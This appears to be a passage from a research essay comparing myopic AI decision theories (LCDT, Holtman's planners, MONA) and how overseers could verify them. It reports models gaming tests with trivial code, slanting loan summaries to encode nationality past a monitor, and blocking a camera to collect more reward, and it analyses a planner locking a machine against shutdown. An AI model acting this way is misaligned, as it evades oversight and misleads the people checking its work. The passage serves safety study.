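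That comparison fits Nash CDT, a variant in which the hostile agents see the planner's act before they respond. In Nash LCDT, they can't respond to the act. If we treat this as a game in which neither side sees the other's choice, the planner's best defence is to start with probability 0.3.

A worst-case planner also has a strong reason to guard a self-running machine. If anyone can switch the machine off, the planner assumes that somebody will, so it values the machine at −6. Adding a locked casing uses up 2 but raises the value to 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. The planner therefore builds the machine with the casing, and people can no longer switch it off.

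### A limit on every fixed prior

An original argument from the general condition for starting a plan shows that no fixed prior can block every plan. Choose any sequence of later actions that has a positive probability p under the prior. Now imagine a plan whose first step costs c and which pays V if exactly that sequence follows, and otherwise nothing. Assume that the later actions cost the same whether or not the planner starts. Starting then gains V − c with probability p and loses c otherwise, for an average of pV − c. The planner starts whenever

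V > c/p.

Some sequence of later actions must have a positive probability, because the probabilities of all the sequences add up to 1. Under the do-nothing prior, the only sequence with a positive probability is to do nothing at every step, and the plan that relies on it is the self-running machine. Under the uniform prior with ten actions and six later steps, each of the million possible sequences has a probability of one in a million. The planner will therefore start a plan that needs a particular sequence if the gain from completing it is more than a million times what the planner loses by starting.

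The uniform prior is the best available in one respect. If there are N possible sequences, every prior must give at least one of them a probability of 1/N or more, and only the uniform prior gives none of them more than 1/N. This argument doesn't apply to the worst-case rule, which isn't a fixed prior because it picks the later actions based on the payoffs. But the worst-case rule still permits any plan that no later action can spoil.

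A limit on rewards would help. Holtman proposes one to discourage an agent from tampering with the sensor that counts its paperclips. Without a limit, even a 1% chance of making the sensor report an enormous number could outweigh any number of paperclips actually made. He caps the reward per step, for example at 5,000 paperclips. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 500,000. If the first step of every plan sacrifices at least 1 unit of reward, a uniform prior over ten actions would then block every plan that needs an exact sequence of six later actions.

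But many first steps, such as sending a message, reduce the planner's utility by almost nothing. If the reduction is 0.001, the same cap blocks only plans with nine or more later steps. Designers could impose a minimum penalty on every act, though this would also discourage useful acts. Neither the cap nor the penalty would stop plans that many different sequences of steps can complete.

### Goals for which the prior doesn't matter

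Designers could instead restrict the planner to a goal for which the prior cancels out, as it did in Iterated Imitation. Hubinger's suggested goal of imitating HCH is one such goal, because the planner can affect later matches only through other decisions.

This removes the planner's own reason for long-term planning, but the system it imitates may still plan. A planner that imitates a factory owner will start a factory whenever the owner would. Shimi drew this distinction in a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The planner may have to reason about the owner's long-term goals to predict the owner's next act, but it doesn't share those goals, and it won't choose today's output to make tomorrow's easier to predict. Its output can be deceptive only if the system it imitates is deceptive. Collman replied that this moves the problem of deception into the simulation without solving it.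 Shimi was less confident than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception.

The prior matters again if the planner can physically alter what it has to match. Suppose the planner earns 1 for correctly forecasting whether tomorrow's temperature will be high or low, and the two are equally likely. Today it can jam the heating, which lowers the payoff by 0.1 and guarantees a low temperature. If the prior gives its later self a probability q of forecasting "low", the expected payoff is q − 0.1 from jamming the heating and 0.5 from leaving it alone, whatever q is. The planner therefore jams the heating if q is above 0.6. So the planner is a safe imitator only if it cannot affect the target except through agents.

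### Planning in an altered world

Holtman's counterfactual planners also use a false model, the "planning world", but it is usually false in different ways from LCDT's. In his main designs, the agent works out its present and later actions together in the planning world. It therefore needs no prior over its later actions, but it can make long-term plans unless the designer prevents this in some other way.

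One way to rule out these priors is to limit how far the planning world extends. Holtman describes an agent that looks N steps ahead at each decision but acts indefinitely. It never starts anything that would take more than N steps to produce a net gain. Unlike the do-nothing prior, this limit can keep the agent from starting a machine that then runs by itself. If a machine takes 6 units to start and yields 1 per step, an agent that looks five steps ahead won't switch it on. The designer still has to choose N, which Shimi and Hubinger didn't know how to do.

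Another of Holtman's designs stops doing anything once someone presses a button, a time limit runs out or its expected utility rises above a set threshold. The planning world contains none of these safeguards, so the agent plans as if it will always be able to continue, which gives it good reason to start the factory. This assumption is the reverse of the do-nothing prior, under which a planner that will continue expects to stop. Holtman's agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button, because in its planning world the button has no effect on what it can do.

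The utility threshold might prevent that plan. With a threshold of 8, an agent that values starting the factory at 9 would stop before taking the first step. The threshold would be less reliable in an LCDT planner, because a pessimistic prior also lowers its estimate of the plan's utility. At q = 0.5, the planner values starting the same factory at 4, which is below the threshold, so it starts building.

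In Holtman's framework, designers can also make an agent indifferent to any variable they choose, by cutting or rerouting the paths through it to the agent's utility. An agent made indifferent to paperclip factories would have no reason to build one for its output, whatever it expected of its later self. But the designers would have to think of factories in advance. Removing every source of utility would make the agent indifferent to everything, so it would no longer pursue its goal.

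### Rewarding each step separately

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes how an agent learns rather than what it believes when it plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", strengthens each action based only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's actual consequences.

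Under MONA, starting the factory earns −1 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer thinks the half-built factory is worth 8, the total is 7, and the agent learns to start. If the overseer sees no value in it, the total is −1, and the agent learns not to. MONA therefore still allows long-term plans, but they depend on the overseer's expectations about the later steps instead of the agent's.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on tasks where an agent could get a high reward through an undesirable multi-step plan. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one already sorted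 list ten times and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, but MONA didn't let the reward for the code reinforce the choice of tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that the correct answer always agreed with nationality but agreed with the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. After ordinary training, the model beat that score by describing applicants of one nationality more negatively, without mentioning nationality. After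 training with MONA, it scored close to 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of MONA that resembles planning with a fixed expectation about a later self. They gave each summary to a frozen model instead of an overseer and used the model's decision as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. Fixing the later policy wasn't enough because that policy still responded to the summary. LCDT goes further and fixes the probability of each decision, so a planner would gain nothing from a slanted summary.

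The researchers also had a frozen model make decisions from the summaries that the agent wrote during ordinary training. At first the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the slanted summaries relied on how an untrained model would read them. Later in training, the agent did better than the frozen model because it had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for a reward of 1 each. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver just one. But if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver them all. Agents with longer planning horizons were more likely to block the camera. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time. That agent learned the intended behaviour about as fast as an untrained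 one did, so MONA can remove an undesirable plan as well as keep an agent from learning one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data that the original team released. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The MONA results used ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced this with approval from two learned classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so its failures may come from too little training. For the same reason, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is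 safe.

How overseers decide what to approve affects which long-term plans get through. The safest option that Farquhar and colleagues describe is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. This rules out starting a factory that the overseers wouldn't know how to finish. A less restrictive option is for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it would do next. The least restrictive option is to let the agent finish the task and approve based on the result, but this would bring back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning. Stricter approval also prevents the agent from learning good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found "Move 37", the surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

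MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will never carry out a harmful multi-step plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its training objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. But the agent might have acquired long-term goals in other training, or the first step of a harmful plan might happen to bring a high reward immediately. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected test answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. LCDT would remove that incentive, but then human approval could no longer guide the planner.

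### What an overseer would have to check

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that an overseer might one day check whether a system decides roughly as LCDT requires and whether its causal model labels the right things as agents. Shimi and Hubinger note that this check could wrongly reject a system that is myopic in some other way. The check could also wrongly pass a system that makes long-term plans, because the prior alone can determine whether a planner starts the factory. The overseer would therefore need to check the prior as well.

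A behavioural test could estimate q for a simple project. The overseer offers the planner two-step projects that each cost 1 to start but have different payoffs. If the planner starts when the payoff is 21 but not when it is 19, its q is about 0.05. An LCDT planner has no reason to fake the result, since it assumes it can't influence the overseer. But the test covers only one later action. With six later steps and ten actions per step, there are a million possible sequences, and the probabilities of individual actions don't determine the probability of a whole sequence.

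The result can also stop holding if the planner learns its prior from experience. Hubinger's case for LCDT is that a planner that behaves well in training isn't doing so to deceive anyone, so developers can expect the same behaviour afterwards. That doesn't follow if the prior can change. Suppose the planner starts with the equivalent of one success in 20 attempts, so q = 0.05. It passes a test with the usual factory, which costs 1 and pays 10, because it would start the factory only if q were above 0.1. After the test, it comes across two projects that each cost 1 and pay 25. It starts both, because 25 × 0.05 is more than 1, and its later self finishes them. Its record is now three successes in 22 attempts, so q is about 0.14, and it will start the factory it turned down in the test.

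Designers could prevent this by freezing the prior, but the planner would still need to learn about the world from data that include its own behaviour. Holtman notes that an agent could learn to predict its own actions from the same records it uses to learn about its environment. His designs never use such a self-model for planning. However, the learned model of the environment might represent the agent's own hardware and use that to predict the hardware's movements, ignoring the action the agent is considering. Holtman thinks random exploration and a preference for simple models will usually prevent this. The overseer of an LCDT planner would have to look for the same fault, because the planner's decisions might then depend on a learned forecast of its later actions as well as on the frozen prior.

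MONA is easier to check in one respect, because developers can inspect the training code to confirm that no reward passes from one step to an earlier one and that the approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. But they can't tell from the code what the trained model predicts its later self will do, or whether it uses that prediction to plan.
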